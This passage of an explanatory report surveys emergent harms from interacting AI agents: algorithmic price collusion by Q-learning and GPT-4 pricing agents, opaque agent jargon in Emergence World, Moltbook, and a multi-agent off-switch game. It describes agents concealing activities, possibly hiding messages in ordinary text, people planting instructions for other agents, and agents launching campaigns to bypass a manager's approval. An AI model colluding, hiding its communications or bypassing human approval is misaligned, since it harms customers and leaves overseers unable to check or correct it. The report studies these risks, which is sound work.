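- **Q(s, a)** is its estimate of all present and future profit from that choice, with later profits counting for less.
- **α** is the learning rate, the weight that new experience gets.
- **π** is the profit it has just earned.
- **s′** is the situation that follows, and **max Q(s′, a′)** is the highest estimate in that row, over every price a′.

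Suppose a cell contains 5, α is 0.15, the program earns 0.3, and the best estimate in the next row is 6. The new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15. The estimate rises a little because the choice was better than expected.

The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually relied more on their tables. They had no information about demand, no instructions to collude and no way to exchange messages. Each session ran until neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods.

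Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The pricing algorithms' profit gain is 0 percent under competition and 100 percent under monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, it ranged from 70 to 90 percent. In the combination studied most closely, it was 85 percent, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32 per period for each seller. It fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

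Two controls suggest that the high prices came from the programs' reactions to each other. When the researchers lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future profits, the profit gain dropped to 16 percent. The gain was also small for programs with no memory, which cannot respond to a rival's price cut.

### One forced price cut

To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to do so. In a typical case, it went like this:

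1. Both programs charge 1.78.
2. The researchers make program A charge less for one period.
3. Program B drops its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. A, free to choose again, charges slightly more than B.
4. Both prices climb back, usually within five to seven periods.

The episode cost A 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit, and such price cuts lost money in more than 95 percent of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting and then raise prices again.

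Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that conclusion. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and found the same high prices and the same drop and return. They then stopped the learning and tested the finished programs in other ways:

- **A forced price rise.** The other program usually dropped its price just as it did after a cut, although a rise takes no customers from it.
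- **A rival that really punishes.** The researchers paired each program with a simple rule that charges a high price until somebody undercuts it, then a low price for ever. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs undercut it.
- **A better way to cheat.** A one-period cut rarely paid, but the best possible plan against the same partner raised profit by 17.5 percent on average.
- **A new partner.** They measured how far prices had risen from the competitive level (0) towards the monopoly level (1). This fell from 0.67 for programs that had trained together to 0.13 for programs from different pairs.

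In nine out of ten pairs of programs, prices returned to the same point or cycle from every starting position. Their return after a price cut is therefore weak evidence of punishment, since prices in these pairs would have returned after any change. On this account, prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they learn that undercutting each other would be profitable.

This is a serious objection to calling the result collusion, because economists usually reserve that word for high prices sustained by a credible threat. The objection matters less to customers, who pay the high price either way. The new-partner test even strengthens the case that the harm is emergent. Each program seeks profit, as it was designed to, but most of the price increase disappears when the researchers separate the pair.

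### Slow learning and simple markets

Some critics doubt that this could happen in a real market. At a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is about eight years if each period lasts five minutes and nearly a century if each lasts an hour.

Calvano and colleagues replied that profits begin to rise long before learning ends, and that companies can first train programs in a simulation. Simulated training alone may not be enough, because programs that have learned to collude with one partner must start again with another. When the researchers rematched programs and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. This reply is only partly convincing, because even a tenth of eight years is a long time to earn poor profits. *Convergence to collusion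 in algorithmic pricing* (2026) offers a better reply, reporting that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive prices much faster, though only in some runs.

The simulated market is also much simpler than a real one. When Calvano and colleagues let a competitor enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60 percent and undercutting was often profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices moved much closer to the competitive level when the programs could choose from 200 prices instead of 15 but had no extra time to learn.

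Whether prices stay high also depends on the algorithm. A Q-learning program updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged and learns nothing about what other prices would have earned. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites evidence from Asker and colleagues that this causes the high prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes work finding that programs don't collude if they experiment enough, and adds that there is no evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices. If two sellers use different programs, one may exploit the other instead of colluding. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a test in which a faster learner exploited a standard Q-learning program.

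The simulations therefore show that programs can learn to keep prices high, but evidence from real markets is needed to estimate how often they do.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the software affected stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays.

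The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from prices. They counted a station as an adopter if its pricing suddenly shifted in ways typical of a program, such as more frequent changes or faster reactions to a rival. Most of these shifts happened around the time the software reached the market.

Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy the software when it expects its local market to change. The researchers therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station. The headquarters' decision affects whether a station gets the software, but probably has little to do with competition on any one road.

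| Local market | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| One station with no nearby rival | No increase after adoption |
| Two stations, one adopts | No increase |
| Two stations, both adopt | Increase |

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated the increase at 28 percent where both stations adopted pricing algorithms. The final article appeared in 2024, so that figure is only a rough guide to their final estimate.

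The pattern of margin increases is more informative than their size. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, stations without rivals should have benefited too, but they didn't. Margins also didn't rise where only one of two stations adopted the software, which is the closest comparison to running the programs separately. This is the best real-world evidence that pricing programs can harm customers by interacting.

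The study doesn't prove that the programs learned to collude. The researchers may have misclassified some stations, and a head office that introduced the software might have changed other policies at the same time. Even if the software caused the increase, nobody outside the companies could inspect how it chose prices. Simple rules that quickly match every price cut might have the same effect as learning. Rival stations may also have used the same supplier. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, wrote in a summary of the study that the software "may have softened competition".

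### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices without long training, which weakens the objection about speed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in a market like Calvano's. In each period, the model received up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes from its previous turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was a machine.

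The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. One repeated the importance of profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. They ran each version 21 times, for 300 periods each time. Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions, but rose higher with the first, which brought total profits close to a monopoly's. A company could easily choose the first wording without meaning any harm.

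Some of the agents' notes contained warnings against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced the agent's notes with such a warning and had it set its price again. Its price rose by an average of about 5 percent of the monopoly mark-up, while notes in favour of undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. This is stronger evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons don't always match what it does.

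The evidence for punishment is weaker. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, a competitor's price cut of 1 was associated with a fall of only about 0.10 in the agent's next price. Under the other instructions, the fall was about 0.02, which could be due to chance. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Fish and colleagues reported that prices also stayed above the competitive level with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

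Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, later tested whether prices still stay high when the sellers differ. They used agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and instructed "patient" agents to consider profits over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
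| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices, and with five sellers the effect nearly disappeared. The three-seller figure is surprising because more competition usually lowers prices. Differences in model size had almost no effect on prices, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price.

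These results support the original finding for well-matched pairs but make it a poor basis for predicting whole markets. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) likewise found that the agents can easily keep prices high, depending on how companies deploy them and which competitors they face. An inspector who checks only the instructions and the model could therefore miss the problem.

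### RealPage and its landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that renters sued the company and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023. The renters alleged that the landlords fed confidential information into the software and received recommendations based on one another's data. The US Justice Department and several states brought similar cases. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

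People often discuss this case together with Calvano's experiment, but the two work differently.

| | Calvano's programs | RealPage, as the renters alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the price | A separate program for each seller | One vendor's software for many landlords |
| Information about rivals | Prices that everyone can see | Confidential data |
| Link between sellers | Reactions to each other's prices | Dealings with the same vendor |

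If the allegations are true, the harm mostly does not meet the test for emergence, because the software was meant to pool rivals' data to recommend rents and the landlords had chosen to take part.

No court has decided whether the renters' claims are true. The defendants who settled with the renters denied wrongdoing. They agreed to pay $359,925,000 in total, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website. Strupp reports that the court approved the settlements in October 2026. The sum doesn't measure how much the software raised rents, because companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

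### What competition law can reach

The main American law against price-fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, applies to a "contract, combination, or conspiracy". European Union law covers agreements and "concerted practices". Both let a company watch its rivals' public prices and respond on its own. Calvano and colleagues write that this is tolerated because authorities thought people rarely manage to collude tacitly, and because a good remedy is hard to devise. For example, a court can hardly order a petrol station to ignore the prices a competitor displays across the road.

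Learning programs weaken the first reason but not the second. They also leave little evidence for a prosecutor, because there is no meeting, message or promise. The economist Timo Klein, whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned that companies might not know what strategy their program had learned. A shared vendor leaves far more evidence, including contracts and data transfers, from which a court can infer an agreement even if the landlords never spoke to one another.

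Recent law has focused on shared vendors. RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting liability, and a judge approved the deal in May 2026. Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up* reports that RealPage must accept a court-appointed monitor and may not market algorithms that use competitively sensitive data less than a year old or from active leases. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* describes the ban more broadly, as covering any confidential information that RealPage gathers to help landlords set rents. Cases against individual landlords continued. *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* (Monterose, 2026) reports that the District of Columbia settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million in September 2026.

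California, New York and Connecticut have passed laws on algorithmic pricing. California's October 2025 law prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, so it still requires a conspiracy. In January 2024, Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a federal bill that would have prohibited algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using competitors' non-public data. It wouldn't have covered Calvano's programs, which use only public prices.

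The Justice Department has warned companies against blaming their software. Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official there, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". The warning pressures companies to understand their pricing programs, but it doesn't make high prices illegal when the programs learn them independently.

Authorities can demand a pricing program and test it in a simulated market, as Calvano and colleagues point out, which gives them an advantage over investigators of human cartels. The new-partner test could show whether high prices depend on a particular pair of programs. Separating the pair might lower prices, but perhaps only until the programs learned to work with their new partners.

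## Quarrelling bots and private machine languages, 2017–2026

Investigators studying competing pricing programs have little to examine except the prices. Programs that edit a website or write to one another leave a full record, but people can misread it or fail to understand it. Both problems appeared in 2017, in popular stories about bots that fought on Wikipedia and chatbots that invented their own language.

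### Bots that undid each other's edits

Volunteers run bots on Wikipedia to do repetitive work such as checking spelling, removing vandalism and updating links. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2017) studied how often these bots undid each other's work. It used the edit histories of 13 language editions from 2001 to about 2010 and identified 1,549 bots.

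Their software compared each version of an article with the earlier ones. If an edit restored an earlier version exactly, they counted it as a revert, meaning that the editor had undone somebody else's change. Rates differed greatly between editions, but the order depends on how one measures them:

| Edition | Reverts of other bots, per bot | Reverts of other bots, per 1,000 bot edits |
|---|---|---|
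| English | 105 | 2 |
| German | 24 | 4 |
| Portuguese | 185 | 6 |
| Arabic | 162 | 11 |

The average Portuguese bot reverted other bots almost eight times as often as the average German one, but most of that gap disappears after adjusting for how much the bots edited. English Wikipedia had 105 reverts per bot but the lowest rate per edit of all 13 editions. Its bots clashed far less than its human editors, who reverted one another about 79 times per 1,000 edits.

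Tsvetkova and colleagues still saw signs of lasting conflict. Pairs of bots reverted each other in turn much more often than pairs of people did. The bots' reverts were typically about a month apart and sometimes continued for years. The researchers concluded that bots designed to help could end up in "continuous disagreement", and newspapers reported that Wikipedia's bots were at war.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, looked at what the bots had actually been doing. One supposed fight, between Xqbot and DarknessBot, went like this:

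1. Wikipedia had an article titled "Japan–United States relations", with a long dash. A second page, under the same title with a hyphen, redirected readers to it.
2. In February 2009 an editor put spaces around the dash, which changed the article's title. Xqbot updated the redirect to match.
3. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again.

The last update restored the redirect page's earlier text, so it counts as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot. But both bots ran the same code, and each was updating the redirect after a person made a change.

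Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions of Wikipedia, up to the end of 2016. About 96 percent came from repairing redirects or maintaining links between language editions. Half happened more than two months after the original edit. They estimated that about 0.5 percent, or some 3,000 reverts in sixteen years, were real conflicts, and that the share was at most 4 percent.

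They also found that in about 94 percent of cases the reverted bot never reverted back on the same article. Tsvetkova and colleagues had found that bots often revert each other in turn, but they counted differently, following each pair of bots across the whole encyclopedia. If Xqbot tidied up after DarknessBot on one page and DarknessBot tidied up after Xqbot on another, the two appeared to be in conflict.

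A few fights were real, including one between Mathbot and FrescoBot. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a long form that repeated the title. FrescoBot shortened these links, and Mathbot's next update lengthened them again. The dispute lasted from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 reverts on one page. It fits the pattern of emergent behaviour because each bot worked as designed, and neither would have kept re-editing the links without the other. It did no harm, because both forms of the link look identical to a reader.

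In July 2016, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II undid each other's edits 396 times across 15 pages. An ordinary bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair, and AnomieBOT limited the damage by restoring them.

Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, so he had some reason to defend its bots. But he and Geiger published their code and data, and their explanation of the redirects is easy to check against the page histories. Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves traced most of the reverts to bots that maintained links between languages. They believed the conflict had ended after 2013, when a central database called Wikidata took over those links.

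The original study's count of reverts holds up, as does the narrower claim that two well-meant bots can undo each other's work for years before anyone notices, but the claim that such conflict was common does not. Wikipedia is also an unusually safe place for bots, because each needs approval and has a known owner, and any administrator can block it. Geiger and Halfaker found no conflict that Wikipedia's editors hadn't already settled.

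### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained chatbots at Facebook to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each side had its own values for the items, hidden from the other side and totalling 10 points. If they reported different deals at the end, both scored zero.

The chatbots first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. This made them fluent but too willing to compromise, so the researchers had one bot practise against a second and adjusted the first according to its score. They kept the second bot fixed because updating both "led to divergence from human language". They also gave the first bot a round of training on human conversations after every four rounds of practice.

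The bot's English still drifted a little. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts people's actual words, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on conversations it hadn't seen. Lewis and colleagues note that this might reflect a change in bargaining strategy rather than worse English. Few of the people who bargained with the bots seemed to realise they were talking to machines.

Coverage became more exaggerated as the story spread. In June, the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) reported only that the researchers had needed to "tweak their model", despite its dramatic title. By the end of July, news sites were publishing a garbled exchange between two bots and claiming that Facebook had shut them down out of fear. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called this coverage irresponsible and pointed out that changing an experiment's settings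 is routine. The team wanted bots that could bargain with people, so bots that spoke gibberish were of no use to it.

### Why any code will do

A simple game shows why nothing kept the bots using English. A sender needs either a hat or a ball, with equal probability, and can say only "hat" or "ball". A receiver hears the word and hands over one of the items. Both score a point if it is the right one.

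| | Receiver understands the words as in English | Receiver swaps their meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Sender uses the words as in English | Always succeeds | Always fails |
| Sender swaps the words | Always fails | Always succeeds |

If both players use the same code, English and its reverse work equally well, so a reward that depends only on the outcome can't favour English.

Now suppose that both are still learning. The sender uses English with probability *p* and the reverse code otherwise, and the receiver does the same with probability *q*. Their chance of success is

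*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Raising *p* changes this chance at a rate of 2*q* − 1, so the sender gains by using more English if *q* is above one half and less if it is below. Each player gains by moving towards the code the other already favours. If the receiver is fixed at *q* = 1, as Facebook's second bot more or less was, the sender always gains by using more English.

Two players who start with English would keep it in this game, but Facebook's bots started with English and drifted. The likely reason is that a real language has many more expressions than the task needs. Suppose that the sender can also say "hat hat":

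1. The receiver happens to understand "hat hat" as a request for a hat.
2. The sender can now use either expression without losing points, and by chance it settles on "hat hat".
3. Neither player uses "hat" any more, so its meaning can change without affecting the score. It may end up meaning "ball".

After many such changes, the pair can bargain well in a code that nobody else understands. A fixed partner prevents the change of meaning in step 3 but not the odd wording in step 2. Training on human conversations discourages both.

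This kind of drift meets the first condition of the test for emergent harm, because each bot learns to score points as its designers intended. It also disappears or nearly disappears when a bot trains without a partner that is also learning. But the drift seen in 2017 did not harm the public.

A group can settle on a code much as a pair can. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, describes a model that he and colleagues published under the same title in 2006. Simple agents met one at a time, proposed names for things and learned from each meeting. They could move from competing names to a single shared one without a leader. Shared conventions also formed in later experiments with groups of language-model agents.

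### Emergence World 2

In September 2026 a New York company called Emergence released the results of a simulation in which agents had developed their own jargon. According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, the company placed ten agents in each of eight simulated worlds for 16 days. Seven worlds each used a single language model for all their agents, and the eighth used a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools and access to real news, and they could earn money, vote and build up memories.

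Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it, but some phrases spread widely:

| Phrase | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| "ledger remembers" | Others will hold your past actions against you | About 5,000 |
| "cold read" | An independent check to settle a dispute | 1,472 |
| "name-first" | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
| "clean null" | The confirmed absence of a signal, used as evidence | 863 |

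In some worlds, the researchers couldn't understand a large share of the messages. The share reached almost 55 percent in the world run by Google's Gemini, about 50 percent with OpenAI's GPT and over 40 percent with Anthropic's Claude. It reached 20 percent with DeepSeek and nearly always stayed below 5 percent with Qwen and Mistral. The world run by Grok died out on the fourth day.

Some of the strange messages make sense once explained. A Claude agent wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". iDNES.cz's *AI si vytváří vlastní jazyk. Lidem může ztížit dohled nad jejím chováním* reports that, according to the researchers, this meant three independent reviewers had checked a paper, which became more accurate as a result. Others remain obscure, such as a DeepSeek agent's remark that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted".

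Slang also doesn't necessarily make language hard to understand. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) attributes the warning about the ledger to an agent built on Mistral, whose world was among the easiest to understand. If all 5,000 uses of the phrase came from that world, each agent there repeated it about 31 times a day, and people could still follow what the agents meant.

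Headlines such as Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) resembled those of 2017. Baronchelli rejects that reading because nobody has shown that the agents invented a wholly new language or deliberately hid their conversations. Some messages were very terse, while others relied on shared metaphors or used technical terms that didn't clearly refer to anything. Barkley reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026) that the company's researchers did say agents tried to conceal some of their activities, but an agent can do that in plain English.

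The figures warrant caution. Emergence helps businesses build AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and its study is a preprint. It also ran each world only once, so the difference between Gemini's 55 percent and Mistral's 5 percent could come from the models or from a few odd phrases that happened to catch on early. The percentages also depend on what the researchers found unintelligible.

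Outsiders can check some of it. Linguists have read transcripts, and Tony Thorne of King's College London compared the language to James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), who all work at the company, link to a public code repository in their paper on an earlier version of the simulation. With a working copy of the platform, other researchers could rerun a simulated world several times and see whether the same model's language becomes equally obscure each time.

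They should also run the agents separately. Ten copies of one model have the same habits, so they may favour the same odd phrase without learning it from one another. If isolated copies of Claude also started writing about cold hands, the phrase would be a quirk of the model and not an emergent convention. In *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, a comment on the linguists' work, Downes (2026) reports less jargon where agents from different models took part. Shared habits could explain this, but it could also be harder for agents from different models to agree on a code. Shared habits can't be the whole explanation, because "cold read" became a common phrase in the mixed world.

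Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how agents' communication changes. Two university researchers lead the project, so it is a useful independent counterpart to a company's own simulation.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, created by Matt Schlicht and launched in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, and people can read the discussions. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act as a personal assistant. Some of the posts that drew attention discussed how agents could talk in private, and it looked as if a society of machines was starting to exclude people.

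*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records that Moltbook's homepage at one point claimed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. That is about one post for every two agents, so a large number of registered agents doesn't mean a large number were active.

How far the agents act on their own is disputed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users "in the interaction loop". This is hard to accept because *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people bypassed the site's checks to post spam and plant instructions for other people's agents. People also write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. One of OpenClaw's standard templates, described in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), includes the instruction to "have opinions".

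An agent may therefore post a manifesto because its owner asked for one, because a template encourages strong views, or because its model learned from years of human forum posts. The post looks the same in each case, so it is difficult to say what share of the striking content people wrote or prompted, and a screenshot of one post is very weak evidence of what agents do unprompted.

*Form Without Function* (2026) offers better evidence because it compared behaviour before and after changes to the site's instructions. The number of posts, comments and upvotes shifted, in some cases overnight, as did the amount of spam, so these came from the instructions. The flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, so the study attributes them to the models. This supports the suspicion that agents can sound alike without having influenced one another.

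The same study found that agents rarely returned one another's attention and hardly ever argued. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also questions whether posting there is social or an "as-if performance", though it allows that agents may have social behaviour unlike ours. A private language needs repeated exchanges in which each side adapts to the other, and Moltbook seems to have had few. Moltbook posts about secret communication are therefore much weaker evidence of a shared code than the transcripts from Emergence World.

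### Agreements that people cannot check

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent have dealt with each other for months. One of their messages reads "cold read waived, clean null on the rest". In the jargon of Emergence World, this could mean that they skipped an independent inspection and treated a lack of complaints as proof that the other goods were sound. An auditor who had the complete log but didn't know the jargon would miss this.

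The harm is that people can no longer check what machines have agreed on. Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, says that observability "is not the same thing as understandability". Niall Curry, an academic in Birmingham quoted by iDNES.cz, says that people who can't follow an exchange can't be sure what the agents did. Patients and others affected by a decision may then be unable to challenge it.

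Agents' messages can become obscure without any agent intending it. Curry suggests that agents may shorten their messages to save computing costs, which could be what their owners want. An obscure message doesn't prove that agents have made an agreement, because it may mean nothing. But an auditor who can't tell whether it hides a decision has a problem in either case.

The evidence so far shows a risk to oversight but no injury to the public. Facebook's bots bargained over imaginary hats, and the agents in Emergence World ran in a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a message board where they wrote sometimes in plain English and sometimes in dense shorthand, which is the clearest sign that the problem can occur outside the laboratory. Agents could also deliberately hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so that even an auditor who understood every word could miss what they had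 agreed.

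## The case that interaction is a risk of its own, 2019–2025

By the late 2010s, researchers had studied harm from interacting machines in telephone networks, stock markets, online shops and robot laboratories, but mostly one field at a time. In a *Nature* article in April 2019, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan and his colleagues called for a single science of "machine behaviour". They wanted researchers to observe machines the way biologists observe animals, and to do so at three scales: one machine, a group of machines, and a mixed group of machines and people.

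That article called for research more than it described what goes wrong. The fullest account of what goes wrong came in February 2025 from Hammond and colleagues, a group of more than 40 authors that included Rahwan, and was published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity. They left out any risk that could arise in much the same way with a single AI system.

### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

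Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as the separately trained driving agents did. One had learned American rules for making way for an ambulance and the other had learned Indian rules, and together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Two models without this training failed in only 2 of 40. The experiment's design largely caused the failure, since the researchers had taught the models opposite rules.

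Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In GovSim, a 2024 test, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time.

In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete. Hammond and colleagues' main real-world example is the German petrol stations. They say the results "strongly suggest" that the pricing programs adapted to collude, which is a stronger claim than Clark and Ershov made about their own study.

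Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent has information that another can't check | A seller's agent can't prove that a used car is sound, so the buyer's agent refuses a good deal |
| Network effects | The pattern of connections changes what the group does | Each agent in a chain rewrites a news story, and small errors add up |
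| Selection pressures | Training or customers' choices favour harmful habits | Companies keep the negotiating agents that win most, so aggressive ones spread |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another | Trading programs speed up one another's sales, as in the Flash Crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can't withdraw a threat | An automatic retaliation system responds to a false alarm |
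| Emergent agency | Harmless systems together gain an ability or goal that none has alone | One model solves the technical steps of a crime and another combines them |
| Multi-agent security | Connections give attackers new routes | A doctored image carries harmful instructions from agent to agent |

Hammond and colleagues tested the rewriting example by having GPT-3.5 rewrite each of 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then answer factual questions about it. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth version. The image example comes from a 2024 simulation with up to a million agents. If the number of agents affected by such an attack doubles each round, it grows from one to over a million in 20 rounds (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

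Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the factors overlap, so the list works better as a checklist than as a theory. It rests on the idea that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe.

### Two loyal agents and one well

Suppose two farmers draw water from the same well, and each has an agent that controls the pump. Each agent has one instruction, to earn its owner as much as possible, and follows it perfectly.

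With normal pumping, each farmer earns £10,000 a year. Heavy pumping adds £3,000 to a farmer's own harvest, but it also lowers the water level, which costs both farmers £2,000 each in electricity. The yearly earnings, with farmer A's first, are:

| | B pumps normally | B pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|
| A pumps normally | £10,000, £10,000 | £8,000, £11,000 |
| A pumps heavily | £11,000, £8,000 | £9,000, £9,000 |

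A's agent earns £1,000 more by pumping heavily, whatever B's agent does, and the same is true for B's agent. So both pump heavily, and each farmer ends up £1,000 worse off than if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The damage grows with the number of farmers. If ten share the well on the same terms, each gains £3,000 but loses £20,000 to the falling water level, which turns a £10,000 profit into a £7,000 loss. Yet any agent that cut back alone would cost its owner another £1,000.

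To AI researchers, "alignment" means making an AI system do what its owner wants. The farmers' agents are already perfectly aligned in this sense, so more alignment can't help. The case also meets both parts of the test for emergent harm, because both agents work as built and heavy pumping would be profitable if each farmer had a separate well. If a village drank from the same well, the harm would also be social.

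One example is enough to prove that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) goes further, claiming that multi-agent systems create dynamics that "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". That is too strong as a general rule. Anyone who has the agents' instructions and the costs of the well can predict the heavy pumping without running the two agents together, although a test of one agent alone would miss the cost to the neighbour.

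Agents can also fail together without competing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes McDonnell and colleagues' study of three agents in a triage system. The agents' joint error rate was 3.53 times what it would have been if they had erred independently, and 57.2 percent of the errors came when the agents agreed. Multiplying the agents' individual error rates would therefore badly underestimate the risk, and a supervisor who took agreement as a sign of safety would miss many of the errors.

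### Agents that accept correction only when alone

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gave a reason why an agent might let people switch it off. Suppose an action is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a person who always judges correctly whether to allow the action, it gets 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 5. An agent that shares the person's interests but is unsure what they want therefore prefers to wait.

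Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, asked whether this still works with two agents. They allow for a person who sometimes chooses badly, which makes waiting less attractive. If the agent's beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve, it waits only if

|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β

Here μ is the value it expects, σ is its uncertainty and β measures how erratically the person chooses. If σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5.

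In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same company. Both want the company to profit, and a manager can approve or stop either campaign. Each agent expects that, if only one campaign runs, its own would earn 0.48 and the other's would lose 0.48. If both run, they share a budget, so the joint profit is 40 percent of the first campaign's profit plus 60 percent of the second's.

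Since 0.48 is within the limit, either agent would wait for the manager if the other had switched off. Together they expect these profits, with agent 1's estimate first:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by launching (0.41) than by waiting (0.39). Agent 2 can work this out, and if agent 1 launches, it prefers to launch too (0.10 against 0.03). If agent 2 launches, agent 1 still prefers to launch (−0.10 against −0.18). Both therefore bypass the manager, although both expect a much better result if they both wait. They do so because a manager who can choose freely might run only one campaign, and each agent expects the other's campaign to lose money.

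This example is delicate because 0.48 is close to the limit and a difference of 0.02 decides agent 1's choice. More generally, if the joint profit is the sum of the two separate profits, agents that wait alone also wait together, because the other campaign adds the same amount to each of an agent's options. But if launching both brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.40 from its own campaign treats it as worth 0.55 when the other launches, which is over the limit, so it stops waiting. Agrawal and colleagues say they found such failures under many other rules for combining profits, though they left most of those results for a longer version of the paper.

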